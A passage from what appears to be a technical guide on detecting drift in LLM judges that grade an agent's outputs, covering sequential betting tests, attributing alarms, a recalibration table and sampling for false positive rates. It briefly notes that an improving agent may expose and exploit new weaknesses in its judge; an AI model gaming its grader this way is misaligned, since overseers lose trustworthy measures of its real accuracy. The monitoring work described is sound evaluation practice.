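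It is hard to tell whether a change is larger than chance would produce. A standard statistical test at the 5% level often gives a false alarm if someone repeats it after every new score. In Li's experiments, a test repeated this way gave false alarms in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

Li's method works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. The stake starts at 1 and grows or shrinks after each re-graded output. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets break even on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore check after every score without increasing the risk of a false alarm. Li makes several bets at once, one for each criterion and direction of change, and raises the alarm threshold to allow for this.

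A second monitor tracks the scores of new outputs. If both monitors raise an alarm at about the same time, the method attributes the alarms to a change in the judge, because such a change makes the second monitor's alarm unreliable. Li tested this by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the method identified a change in the judge in all 60 runs. When Li switched to a stricter prompt instead, the method identified the correct cause in 110 of 120 runs. On a second dataset, of text summaries, it did so in all 240 runs.

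An anchor of old outputs would have missed the problem in Zhou's experiment, where the agent's answers changed and the judge model did not.

### When to recalibrate, and on which samples

The right sample depends on what has changed.

| Change | What to check |
|---|---|
| New judge model or prompt | Re-grade the existing anchor, then a labelled sample of current outputs |
| New version of the agent | Label fresh outputs from both the old and new versions |
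| New kind of task | Label outputs from those tasks and report their error rates separately |
| Judge tuned on human labels | Test it on labelled outputs that played no part in the tuning |

An agent that is still improving needs a fresh sample before every audit, because the improvement loop may have exposed a new weakness in the judge since the last audit. A sharp rise in the acceptance rate is a reason to label some outputs sooner. The check is still needed when the rate is steady, because the judge can become more lenient while real accuracy falls, leaving the rate unchanged.

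The developer should label a random sample of outputs, not a selection of disputed cases. If the developer deliberately includes extra rejected outputs, the calculation must weight each group by its true share of all outputs, as in the formula for accepted and rejected outputs.

A random sample may contain too few mistakes to measure the FPR. If an agent is right 90% of the time, 100 labels will include only about 10 wrong outputs. Even with 50 wrong outputs, a judge that accepts five of them could have a true FPR from about 4% to 21%. Planting errors in good outputs is an easy way to get more wrong ones, but the judge may find planted errors easier to spot than the agent's own, so the developer should report the FPR for each kind separately.
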